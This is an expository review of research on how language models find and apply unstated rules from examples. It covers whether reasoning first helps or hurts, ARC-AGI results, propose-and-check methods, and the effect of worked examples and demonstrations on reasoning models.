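Even when the examples fit only one rule, a model has to find that rule (rule induction) and then apply it to the new case (rule execution), and it can fail at either step. Given 1+1=3, 1+2=4 and 2+2=5, a model might correctly write "add the numbers, then add one" but answer 10 to 3+5. Another model might write "double the first number, then add one", which the second example contradicts, and still give the correct answer, 9. That answer can't have come from the written rule, which gives 7.

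Most experiments on finding an unstated rule use examples that give answers without reasoning, so any reasoning is the model's own, written after it reads the examples and before it answers. Two studies in 2025 found that this reasoning often made performance worse, although prompting models with "Let's think step by step" had helped on school maths.

### Direct answers on nine datasets

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, gave 16 models 8,594 problems from nine datasets. They gave each model the same examples under two instructions, one to answer without any explanation and the other to reason first. None of the models was a reasoning model.

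| Dataset | What the rule transforms | Direct answering | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Coloured grids | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| MiniARC | Small coloured grids | 17.1% | 10.4% |
| 1D-ARC | Single rows of coloured cells | 41.3% | 34.9% |
| RAVEN | Rows of abstract symbols | 17.3% | 7.4% |
| List Function | Lists of numbers | 44.6% | 38.8% |
| SCAN | Commands into actions | 62.8% | 60.0% |
| MiniSCAN | Invented words into other invented words | 20.9% | 17.2% |
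| COGS | English into a formal language | 19.7% | 14.9% |
| SALT | English into an invented language | 37.7% | 34.2% |

Direct answering did better than reasoning first on all nine, by an average of 5.1 percentage points. More elaborate reasoning did even worse. The model scored 8.0 points below direct answering when prompted to alternate between thoughts and actions, and 9.6 points below when prompted to imagine three experts discussing the problem.

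On COGS and List Function, where Zheng and colleagues could vary the number of examples, the gap widened as they went from 3 examples to 15. If reasoning helped a model extract more from the examples, we would expect the gap to narrow.

A few of the stronger models were exceptions to the averages. When reasoning first, DeepSeek-V3 achieved the best score on List Function, 58.3%, and the largest Llama-3.1 achieved the best on SALT, 59.7%.

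### Reciting sonnets before answering

One possible cause is the distance that reasoning puts between the answer and the examples and question, typically 150 to 500 tokens. To test whether distance alone does harm, Zheng and colleagues had six models recite one, two, four or eight Shakespeare sonnets, each about 150 tokens long, before answering. In another version, the models counted down to one from a number between 50 and 400. Accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer.

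Reciting a sonnet as filler is a task in itself, so distraction may explain part of the fall. Filler doesn't always hurt, though. Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly better at maths with 300 filler numbers in the prompt. On MiniARC and COGS, the models did better after filler than after reasoning, even when the filler was longer, so the content of the reasoning must have caused part of the fall.

In a second test, Zheng and colleagues took the reasoning each model had written, removed its conclusion, put the rest before the examples and had the model answer directly. The models did much better than with the reasoning in its usual place, but worse than with no reasoning. This fits the distance explanation, although models may also be better at ignoring bad reasoning when it comes at the start of a prompt.

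To find out what was wrong with the reasoning, they tested induction and execution separately. One task well suited to this is MiniSCAN, which gives the model 14 examples of an invented language. Some words have a direct translation ("throds" becomes "gloiark"), and others are operations. For instance, "glaently" repeats what came before it three times, and "thrioks" swaps the parts on either side of it. They asked six models only to state the rules in one prompt, and gave them the correct rules to apply in another.

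The models were better at applying rules than at finding them. They passed separate tests of both skills on only 5.32% of the MiniSCAN problems, but solved 16.65% when they reasoned and answered in the ordinary way. At least two thirds of their correct answers therefore came on problems where they had failed one or both tests.

A case from List Function shows what this looks like. The model saw three examples:

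> [81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89] → [41, 0, 89]
>
> [43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22] → [22]
>
> [20, 89, 0, 53, 73] → [53, 73]

The correct rule is to keep everything after the first zero. The largest Llama-3.1 model described the rule as keeping each number smaller than the one before it, apart from zeros, and wrote a short program for it. On the test list, [18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93], that program gives [89, 21, 53, 40], but the model gave the correct answer, [53, 40, 93].

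Zheng and colleagues conclude that when a model reasons first, its answer depends on both the written reasoning and the process it uses to answer directly. In their account, the written rule is usually poor and makes the direct process less accurate, as does the distance the reasoning adds between the examples and the answer. Among problems that models got right after reasoning, cases where the stated rule was wrong but direct answering worked outnumbered the opposite cases by 7.5 to 1 on List Function and 3.6 to 1 on MiniSCAN.

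I would expect a similar imbalance if some problems were easier to answer than to explain, so these ratios don't show how the two processes interact.

Answering a single MiniSCAN question also may not require every rule in the language, so a model can get one rule wrong and still reach the correct answer by correctly applying the rules the question does require.

### Good predictions without the rule

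A model might also infer the wrong rule because the examples fit more than one. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, October 2026) excluded this possibility. Each item had seven or eight attributes, each set to low, medium or high, and a hidden rule based on a few of them decided the item's label. A rule might require attribute 2 to be high and attribute 5 to be low or medium. Other rules joined the conditions with "or", or required a minimum number of them to hold. The prompt contained 100 or 200 labelled items, enough to eliminate every competing rule of the permitted kind.

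Four models with 24 to 72 billion weights predicted the labels of new items with 67% to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When they had to state the rule and then apply it, their accuracy was only 50% to 63%. They never picked out exactly the right attributes, and on average they named about seven, nearly all the attributes there were. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on the same items and found that applying the stated rule made 32% to 39% of the correct predictions wrong and corrected far fewer of the wrong ones.

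The models' predictions are too inaccurate to show that they had learned the rule but couldn't state it. A model that had learned the rule and could apply it would get every item right. Comparing each new item with similar ones in the prompt would probably be enough to score 70% or 80%, without inferring a rule.

Asking the models to reason step by step or revise their own answers did not reliably improve the rules they stated, but training did. After fine-tuning on both stating rules and making predictions, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters recovered the full rule 97% of the time, up from zero, and its prediction accuracy rose from 64% to 98%. It did about as well on the two forms of rule it had not trained on. When Liu and colleagues trained it only to state rules, its prediction accuracy fell to chance, so learning one task does not automatically teach the other.

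*Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite failure in the same month. It gave models between 100 and 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and had them identify each player's strategy from a list, then continue the game as those players would. Some players chose at random with fixed odds, and others reacted to earlier rounds, for example by copying the opponent's last move.

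A simple statistical program identified every player correctly, so the transcripts contained enough evidence. The language models did worse, and longer transcripts generally made them less accurate. They also had trouble applying strategies. When a strategy depended on the previous two rounds instead of one, DeepSeek's reasoning model still identified the players well but broke those players' rules more often. In a related test with sequences of letters, most models did poorly when each letter depended on the previous eight. Giving them the rule did not reliably fix this, and the failures that remained were in applying it.

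### Chess pieces with secret moves

In the second discouraging study of 2025, *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) wrote transcripts of four games (chess, Texas Hold'em poker, dice and blackjack) and asked eight models only to state the rules behind them. Some rules were ordinary, such as a chess piece moving diagonally. Others were invented, such as a chess piece moving any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally, or three dice showing the same prime number beating every other roll.

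Most models got more than 90% of the ordinary rules right, as expected, since they know these games. On the special rules, the four reasoning models did worse than the four non-reasoning models. On one special chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%.

GPT-4o also judged each stated rule against the true one three times, and the majority verdict counted. This is a reasonable way to allow for differences in wording, but one of the printed verdicts looks doubtful. The hidden blackjack rule was that a pair of different suits loses, and the model wrote that any pair loses. GPT-4o marked this wrong, but in a single pack, two cards of the same rank always have different suits, so the two rules are the same.

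Jin and colleagues explain the results with a model of how error changes as reasoning goes on. In slightly simplified form,

> eₖ = (1 − γα) · eₖ₋₁ − γε

Here eₖ is the distance between the model's belief and the truth after step k. The number α is how relevant the step is to the problem, γ is how far the model moves in response to it, and ε is a random mistake in carrying it out. A relevant step shrinks the old error but adds a little new error.

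An invented example shows how error can fall and then rise. The average squared error starts at 100, and each relevant step cuts it to a quarter and then adds 3. The error falls to 28, 10, 5.5 and then 4.4 after the fourth step, which is the best place to stop if the later steps are irrelevant (α = 0). Those steps don't reduce the error but still add 3 each, so it rises to 7.4 and then 10.4.

Jin and colleagues present this U-shaped curve as a general theorem, but their equation doesn't seem to imply it. If all the steps are equally good, the average squared error either keeps falling towards a floor or keeps rising. In the example it would settle at 4. The error falls and then rises only if later steps are worse than earlier ones, or if the model gives them too much weight. That could easily happen when a model settles on a bad rule and elaborates on it, but the rise would then come from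 how the model reasoned in that case, not from the number of steps.

Their error counts support the same conclusion. Two people read the failed reasoning of three models and found that stopping too early or too late accounted for less than 8% of the failures in every game, while mistakes within a step accounted for most of them. The most common mistake was doing arithmetic on things that aren't numbers, such as card suits and chess pieces, which made up between 40% and 61% of failures. Models also generalised from too few cases or invented rules that nothing in the transcript supported.

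The researchers then tried to improve the reasoning without retraining the models. They gave it a fixed structure (list the relevant objects, propose rules, check them against new cases), added worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and limited it to 1,000 tokens. With all three changes, accuracy on several special rules in chess and dice rose by 20% to 40%. The reasoning models also overtook the others in most of the games, so reasoning was not harmful in itself, even for these models.

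### Reasoning, or the models of 2025

The games study also didn't match its models for size. It compared a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion weights to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. It also compared the small version of Grok-3 to Grok-2, and a Qwen model with 32 billion weights to Qwen's largest model of the time. A smaller model might well do worse at finding hidden rules whether it reasons or not. This objection applies less to the comparison between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, and o3 also did worse on the special rules, so size is probably not the whole explanation.

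*The Curse of CoT* contains a better comparison. Zheng and colleagues tested three reasoning models on three of their datasets, including the full-size DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3. Their results for V3 under both instructions make it possible to set three conditions side by side:

| Model and method | MiniARC | COGS | RAVEN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, direct answering | 27.5% | 30.8% | 21.1% | 26.5% |
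| DeepSeek-V3, told to reason first | 15.4% | 14.0% | 9.0% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 24.0% | 27.6% | 26.8% |

Zheng and colleagues emphasise that R1 did no better than direct answering, even though the reasoning models used about 40 times as many output tokens as the ordinary models. The other two reasoning models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, averaged only 18.7% and 13.5%. But R1 was twice as accurate as V3 when V3 reasoned. Training a model to reason had removed the accuracy penalty for reasoning, at least on average, and on RAVEN it had turned a loss into a gain.

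By 2026 the advantage of reasoning first could be large. In the rock-paper-scissors study, Wang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash with and without its reasoning mode. They gave it the true history of a game and asked only for the next move, so earlier mistakes could not accumulate. It got 52.5% of moves right without reasoning and 93.3% with it. Even among players whose strategy it had identified correctly, it got 66.7% right without reasoning and 97.2% with it, so reasoning clearly helped with execution. It is less clear whether reasoning helped as much with induction, because the prompt listed the possible strategies and the model only had to choose one.

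### Grid puzzles and games without instructions

The best-known test of finding unstated rules is ARC, which the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids and asks for the output that goes with a new grid. Here is a small invented puzzle in the same style, with digits for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

```
Example 1        Example 2        Test
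2 0 0   0 0 0    0 4 0   0 0 0    7 0 0
0 3 0 → 0 0 0    0 5 0 → 0 4 0    0 0 8 → ?
0 0 0   2 3 0    0 0 6   0 5 6    3 0 0
```

The coloured cells fall until they land on the floor or on another cell. The second example matters because it shows that cells stack, which the first does not. In the test grid, the 7 lands on the 3 and the 8 drops to the floor, so the rows of the answer are 0 0 0, 7 0 0 and 3 0 8. Real puzzles usually have larger grids and less familiar rules.

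ARC now has three versions. ARC-AGI-1 is the original set, which Zheng and colleagues used, and ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of simple games with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

| Version | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 10.0%, the average of ordinary models answering directly in 2025 | Effectively saturated |
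| ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03%, the best competition entry of 2025 | 91.25%, the best competition entry of 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.51%, the best leading model in March 2026 | 81.2% in the standard set-up, 100% with reasoning carried over between moves |

The 2025 competition score comes from the organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports the 2026 scores, from the results of 4 December, in *ARC Prize 2026*. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the news site The Decoder described the first two versions as effectively saturated. On ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard set-up, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in the other set-up.

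ARC-AGI-3 percentages compare the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed on their first attempt, and 100% means matching or beating the human baseline on every level. A model that wins but takes many more actions than people did therefore gets a low score, so the percentage is not the share of games solved.

These results suggest that reasoning doesn't prevent models from finding rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that an earlier Astra model in the standard set-up scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort, 54.8% at high and 62.7% at maximum. Maximum effort also cost the least of these three, at about $26,000 compared with $48,000 for medium, because the model needed fewer actions to finish each game.

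Keeping a model's reasoning between moves also matters. If its theory of a game is lost after each move, it has to find the rule again. The standard set-up keeps only the notes a model saves, while the alternative keeps its reasoning from one move to the next. With the alternative, GPT-6 Astra scored above 98% at every one of those effort levels. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6, whose higher score came from both keeping its reasoning and compressing long histories.

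The ARC results are limited evidence on whether reasoning first helps. The effort scores compare different amounts of reasoning rather than reasoning with direct answering. Faisal attributes the 2026 progress partly to adaptation during the test, which can include changing a model's weights to suit the puzzle, and changing weights is not in-context learning. Developers have also had years to practise on puzzles of this type. None of these studies reran the nine datasets from *The Curse of CoT* on current models with reasoning switched on and off, which would be the most direct check.

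Still, the evidence fairly consistently suggests that the main problem in 2025 was the models and their short reasoning. With a few hundred tokens, an ordinary model had room to settle on one rule but seldom went back to test it.

### Proposing rules and checking them

Testing a rule is often much easier than finding it. The program that Llama-3.1 wrote for the list problem fails on the first example, so running it once would have exposed the mistake: it keeps the 18 that the correct output leaves out.

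A method that proposes many rules and checks each of them can therefore succeed even if most proposals are bad. Suppose that a model proposes the right rule 10% of the time and that its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of m proposals is right is

> 1 − 0.9ᵐ

If each proposed rule independently has a 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right rises from 10% with one proposal to 88% with 20. Checking the proposals against the examples can then eliminate the wrong ones, if the examples are enough to identify the rule. Otherwise, several proposals will fit and the model will still have to guess.

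Researchers have used this idea with language models for several years. Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Qiu and others in which a model writes hypotheses in words, refines them and applies the result to new cases. ARC Prize (2025) identified such "refinement loops" as the approach its benchmark was demonstrating that year.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes Schema, a system built around existing models without changing their weights. The model first identifies the objects on the screen and which of their properties matter. It then writes the game's rules as a program and tests it against everything that has happened so far. The model revises the program if a prediction fails, and uses it to plan moves once it works. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without Schema and 95.35% with it.

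Some of that gain has other sources. When a game went badly, Schema played it again at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. It also kept a record of the whole game, which OpenAI's experiment showed helps a good deal on its own. But a second attempt is unlikely to explain all of an 82-point rise. Newer models seem to do something similar without being told to. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra writing the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and using them to plan.

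The proposals don't have to come from a language model. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program with no neural network that searches for short programs to fit the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computing time on each. That is slightly more than half the winning score in the 2025 competition, though on a different set of puzzles, and it suggests how much search and checking can do alone.

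Checking works less well when the model does it itself instead of running a program, which does not misread examples. Self-revision did not reliably help the models that Liu and colleagues tested, perhaps because a model that misreads 200 examples while forming a rule will misread them again while checking it. No form of checking helps if the right rule is never proposed, which may be why the propose-and-check prompt in Hero's Journey helped one model find the right weapon but did not reliably help with changed procedures.

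## Worked examples for models trained to reason

In 2022, worked examples helped models with school maths mainly by getting them to write out their reasoning, and one generic sentence did that nearly as well. A reasoning model does this without being asked. A worked example could still show it a method it would not have found, or make clear what the prompt writer wants. But the example takes up space in the prompt, and its method may be wrong for the new problem.

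### Answers that the grader could read

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* tested models including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, with up to 72 billion weights, on problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder set of high-school competition problems. Most of the models could already write step-by-step solutions to maths problems, though none were reasoning models. Every prompt, with or without examples, included instructions to reason step by step and to put the final answer in a box using a typesetting command.

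On GSM8K, models scored higher without examples than with eight worked examples once the researchers had the grading software read boxed answers. The standard software took the last number in the output as the answer, and it often misread solutions that had the answer in a box. Models that had seen examples were more likely to finish in a format the software could read, so the examples at first seemed to raise accuracy.

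That first comparison was slightly unfair, because it corrected the grading only for prompts without examples. Later tests corrected the grading for all prompts and tried seven ways of choosing the examples. Prompts with examples usually did no better than prompts with none, and the occasional gains were around 0.2 percentage points. Solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or a larger Qwen model made better examples than the standard ones, but they also rarely beat a prompt with no examples.

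The researchers also replaced half the words in the examples with "XXX" or shuffled all of them. This usually made little difference, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model sometimes did slightly better with half the words replaced. The researchers conclude that strong models tend to ignore worked examples, and support this with attention maps in which the examples receive little attention. The maps are weak evidence because they show a single head or an average over many, and a few heads can be enough for a model to use the examples. Gemma-2, for example, could not do off-by-one addition without six of its 672 heads.

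The errors also suggest that the examples affected the models' output. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were in both groups. So adding the examples corrected 92 answers and introduced 91 new errors. Any change to a prompt can change whether a model gets a borderline problem right, so this doesn't show that the model learned anything from the examples.

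Three weaker models still gained significantly from examples under the corrected grading: Llama-2 and the first Qwen model, each with 7 billion parameters, and a Llama-3.2 model with 1 billion. The paper compares this to human learning, in which beginners depend on worked examples and experts rely on what they already know. That could explain why examples stop helping stronger models, but not why they would lower accuracy.

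### Examples in someone else's style

One possible reason for lower accuracy is that the examples pull a model away from its usual way of writing solutions. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, August 2026) compared several kinds of prompt on GSM8K. It used three models with 7 to 8 billion weights: Mathstral, which Mistral tuned for maths, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1. The examples were either solutions from the dataset or the model's own correct solutions to other problems.

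| Prompt | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, problem only | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Eight examples from the dataset | 73.0% | 86.4% | 79.8% |
| Eight of the model's own solutions | 83.3% | 89.4% | 75.8% |
| Eight of its own solutions, written after "Let's think step by step" | 85.5% | 91.5% | 82.0% |

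Mathstral lost almost 11 points with examples from the dataset but only half a point with its own examples, so the loss came mostly from the content of the examples rather than their presence. Pushkin and colleagues think a model that already reasons well gains little from an example's guidance but still has to adapt to the example's style and format, which distracts it from the problem.

Llama-3.1 still needed some prompting to reason before answering. In one printed solution, it started with an answer of 16 litres, worked out the correct figure of 15, and then went back to 16. Dataset examples raised its score by more than 12 points, but the generic sentence raised it by 14.

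Dataset examples lowered Qwen2.5's score less than Pushkin and colleagues suggest in their text. They write that the model never scored above 83.4% with these examples, but their table includes a score of 87.6% with four examples, one point below its score with none.

They also found a case of the grading problem. Solutions in GSM8K have a special marker before the final answer, and one grading method searches for that marker. By that method, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% with one example and 81.1% with 16. When the researchers had the model restate its final answers, the same solutions scored 86.9% and 84.5%. The examples had taught the model to write the marker, but its accuracy had fallen slightly.

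### Reasoning models with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning

These examples were short, and people had written most of them with weaker models in mind. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested whether better examples would help reasoning models. They took long solutions by DeepSeek-R1 from a collection of 114,000 problems and, for each test question, chose the examples with the most similar questions. They evaluated three Qwen3 models and two models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1 on AIME 2025 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

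Every model did worse on both tests when given examples, and generally even worse when given more. On AIME, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 percentage points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA, the losses were 1 to 5 points with one example and 4 to 8 with three. A model with 32 billion weights lost accuracy too.

An unfamiliar style can't easily explain this, because the two DeepSeek models had trained on R1's solutions. Length may explain some of it. In the AIME tests, the reasoning in an example averaged about 6,100 tokens, and its written answer added about 750. Three examples would use more than 20,000 of the roughly 32,000 tokens the experiments allowed, leaving around 12,000 for the new problem. That may not be enough for a hard AIME problem, but even a single example lowered accuracy, and it would have left plenty of room.

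The examples stay in the prompt throughout, so they can affect both the model's reasoning and its final answer. After reading incorrect solutions, Wang and colleagues proposed two other causes.

The first is that the model copies from a problem that only looks similar. In one chemistry case, the example and the new question both contained the phrase "arrange the compounds in order". The example ordered compounds by how crowded their molecules were. The new question needed a different principle, but the model used a similarly crude ranking and overlooked the exceptions.

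Their main illustration of copying is less convincing. The new problem was about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The example split the same digits into two groups with sums of about 18. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18, which Wang and colleagues treat as a copied mistake.

But that conclusion is correct. For a number divisible by 11, the two sums must differ by a multiple of 11. They add up to 36, so their difference is even and must be 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need sums of 29 and 7, and four different digits from this set can't make those sums, so both must be 18. The model may still have reached this conclusion by copying, or failed to apply the rule that the last digit must be even.

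The second proposed cause is that the model fails to carry over a useful strategy. In one physics case, the worked example had three steps for calculating how far a particle travels before it decays: working out its lifetime at rest, lengthening that lifetime to account for the particle's speed, and multiplying the result by the speed. The new problem needed the same steps, but the model skipped the second.

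In another case, the new problem was to seat people in a row of 16 chairs so that nobody had a neighbour on both sides, which rules out three occupied chairs in a row. The example listed forbidden pairs of neighbours, and Wang and colleagues say the model should have listed neighbouring seats in the same way. Instead it ruled out any two people sitting together. They count this as a failure to carry over the strategy, but the model could equally have copied the example's rule about pairs. The two causes are hard to tell apart, and a few chosen cases don't show how common either is.

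### Taking the method out of the example

As a quick fix, the researchers first tried removing the example from the prompt after the model had written its reasoning but before it gave its final answer. This worked better than leaving the example in, but not as well as using no example. Most of the remaining harm was presumably in the reasoning itself.

Their full remedy, Insight-to-Solve, keeps the example's solution away from the new solution altogether:

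1. The model compares the two questions without solving the new one. It might note that both involve remainders but that the new one also requires an even number.
2. It reads the example's solution alongside this comparison and writes down the techniques that should carry over.
3. It solves the new problem using those notes, with the example's solution removed.

A longer version adds as many as three rounds in which the model looks for a flaw in its draft, checks the proposed correction and revises. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over five runs. Two of the methods use no examples. In one, the model revises its own solution, and in the other, it solves each problem 32 times and takes the most common answer.

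| Method | DeepSeek, 7 billion | DeepSeek, 14 billion | Qwen3, 1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no example | 42.0% | 50.0% | 36.0% |
| Self-revision, no example | 45.3% | 56.7% | 34.7% |
| Insight-to-Solve | 48.0% | 54.0% | 41.3% |
| Insight-to-Solve with revision | 51.3% | 60.0% | 42.7% |
| Most common of 32 answers, no example | 52.0% | 62.0% | 44.7% |

The remedy turned a loss into a gain of about 7 to 10 points. On GPQA the gain was between 3 and 4 points. The example doesn't account for all of this, since revision without an example also helped the two DeepSeek models. Comparing the two methods that include revision suggests that the example added between 3 and 8 points. But that is only one or two more problems solved on AIME, which has 30, and the two methods revise in different ways. A control with notes from an unrelated example would show more clearly whether the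 method in the example helped.

On AIME, voting over 32 answers without any example did slightly better than the remedy from Wang and colleagues. Voting is also simpler, although they estimate that it takes about as many model calls as the longer version of their remedy. On GPQA, the remedy beat voting for two of the three models.

GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, had the largest reported gain, rising from 34% to 48% on AIME. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points.

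### From 16 examples to 128

Models that accept very long prompts can take far more than three examples. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) tested prompts with up to 128 worked examples on maths problems and questions about detective novels. Most of the examples used the fairly short solutions that came with the datasets.

Adding examples had unstable effects on models not trained to reason and often lowered their accuracy, even for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Reasoning models tended to improve. On geometry problems from MATH, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, and its reasoning became 24% shorter. DeepSeek-R1 also improved on maths as the number of examples grew.

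The trend was less regular than this suggests. Qwen3's geometry score was flat up to 64 examples and then jumped, while its score on the detective questions fell from 76.0% to 72.7%. GPT-5.2 stayed at about 75% on geometry regardless of the number of examples, but rose from 80.5% to 85.7% on the detective questions.

These results could be consistent with the finding that three examples are worse than one, because the two studies measured different things. The tables in Chung and colleagues' paper start at 16 examples, so accuracy may have fallen between zero and 16 before it rose. Their examples were also much shorter than R1's solutions, and the researchers did not normally choose them for similarity to the test question.

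Choosing the most similar questions as examples led to lower accuracy on reasoning tasks than choosing the least similar ones or using an unselected set. One test problem was about a right-angled triangle with a line drawn from the right angle to the longest side. The example with the closest wording was about a chain of right-angled triangles with 60-degree angles, and its method was no use for the new problem. This supports the idea that similar-looking examples mislead models. Similar examples did help models sort bank customers' questions into categories, presumably because similar questions often belong in the same category.

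Chung and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning models used the steps. They kept every question and answer but replaced each solution with the one from the first example, so every question after the first had steps for a different question.

| Geometry examples | Qwen3, 8 billion: 16 examples | 128 examples | Qwen3, 14 billion: 16 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 57.6% | 67.0% | 66.2% | 73.1% |
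| Steps from the first example | 57.6% | 65.8% | 67.0% | 70.6% |

They take the drop at 128 examples as direct evidence that models absorb procedures from the steps. But with the wrong steps, the smaller model kept 87% of its improvement from extra examples, so most of that improvement must have come from something else in the prompt, perhaps the range of questions and answers. Its drop was only 1.2 points, which reordering the examples could produce. The larger model kept about half of its improvement, which is better evidence, though still a single comparison.

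A model's own solutions worked well as examples here too. On number theory, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 94.4% with 128 of its own solutions, which the researchers had not checked for correctness, and 91.2% with the dataset's solutions. On geometry, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model given 16 examples scored 35.6% with its own wrong solutions and 23.6% with the dataset's correct ones. Chung and colleagues conclude that a model needs examples it can easily follow. This isn't a firm rule, because the smaller Qwen3 model did better with 16 or 32 of the larger one's solutions than with its own, which were better only from 64 examples upwards.

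### The order of the examples

On reasoning tasks, the order of the examples mattered more as their number grew, whereas earlier research on classification had found the opposite. Chung and colleagues suspected that abrupt changes of subject were to blame. To measure them, they used a second model to turn each example into a list of numbers e, which acts as a point in a space where similar texts are close together. A sequence of examples then traces a path, and its turn at example i is

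> θᵢ = angle between (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁) and (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ)

The total turning is the sum of the angles. Across random orders of 128 maths examples, accuracy tended to be lower when the total turning was higher, with a correlation of about −0.55.

They then looked for orders in which the path turned little. With 64 geometry examples, such an order raised GPT-5.2's score from 75.4% to 80.8%. As a control, they arranged the same examples so that neighbours were still similar but the path turned sharply, and this order consistently did worse than the smooth one. The smooth order did not always beat the original. On number theory, its effect on Qwen3 was small and mixed, from a loss of 1.1 points with 16 examples to a gain of 1.5 with 64.

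Good ordering also changed how much extra examples helped. With smoothly ordered geometry examples, GPT-5.2 scored 81.2% with 16 examples and 76.0% with 128.

### Demonstrations for a robot

Maths problems state exactly what to find, but instructions for a robot usually leave something out, so a demonstration has more to add. In *Encore* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote programs to control a robot arm, ran them in a simulation and corrected them. For each task, the model received either three recordings of a person operating the robot or none.

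A recording contained images from key moments, the times when the gripper opened or closed, and the arm's full path. The model analyzed it with code it wrote. The model's weights did not change, so this is still in-context learning, though it is more active than continuing a list of solved problems.

The main test had 60 tasks. In half of them, the objects were in different places than in the recordings, and in the other half, the model was told to do something that no recording showed. The model could try its program on 15 starting positions before Kang and colleagues tested the final version on 50 others.

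| Result | Three demonstrations | No demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where the first program succeeded at least once | 29 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Median version at the first success | 2nd | 4th |
| Median development time | 31 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Success rate of the final programs | 96.3% | 94.9% |

The demonstrations made the model's first attempt much better, but without them it could find most of the same information by trial and error. They saved hardly any time overall, because reading the recordings took up part of the time gained. With only one demonstration, the final success rate was 93.0%, slightly lower than with none.

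The final rates differed only slightly overall, but they differed greatly on two tasks. One task was to open the bottom drawer of a cabinet, and the recordings showed someone opening the middle drawer. Without recordings, the model tried 33 versions of its program, concluded that the robot could not grip the bottom handle, and failed all 50 tests. In the recordings, the person tilted the gripper and pushed down while pulling. The model with recordings used the same technique on the bottom drawer and passed all 50 tests.

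The opposite happened when the task was to put a plate on top of a cabinet. The model with recordings stopped after 11 versions and failed every test, while the model without them continued, found a way to lift the plate by its 23rd version, and passed every test. A demonstration can supply a method the model's own search misses, but a model given one may also stop searching too soon.

In a second set of tasks, the instructions did not fully state the goal. For example, one task's instructions were to build a tower from wooden blocks and boards, but they did not specify what it should look like. Across the first ten of these tasks, the programs succeeded in 95 of 450 tests with three demonstrations and in none without them. All 95 successes came from four tasks on which the model without demonstrations had worked out how to handle the objects but not what to do with them. Supplying a missing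 goal is probably the clearest use for examples with a capable model, since reasoning cannot recover a goal that is in neither the instructions nor the model's training.

Incomplete demonstrations could hurt performance. When the task was to stack three blocks, the programs succeeded 43 times out of 50 with full recordings, 10 times with none, and never with only the images. Kang and colleagues found that the model used up its attempts trying to reconstruct the measurements behind the images. When the task was to press buttons in the right order, the programs succeeded all 50 times with only the images.

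The model also needed to test its programs to do well. In an earlier version of the experiment, it succeeded in 440 of 450 trials on one group of tasks when it could test and correct its programs, but in only 117 when it had the demonstrations and could not test.

### What developers recommend

Developers still recommend examples, mainly to control what the output looks like. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, calls them one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure. It recommends varying the examples so that the model does not pick up an unintended pattern.

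The guide also recommends worked examples for reasoning models, because they influence how Claude reasons about similar problems. Each example should give a problem, the method to apply and the expected answer. This format is closer to the short notes in Insight-to-Solve than to a full R1 solution with its false starts. Anthropic adds that a general instruction such as "think thoroughly" often works better than a step-by-step plan written by a person.

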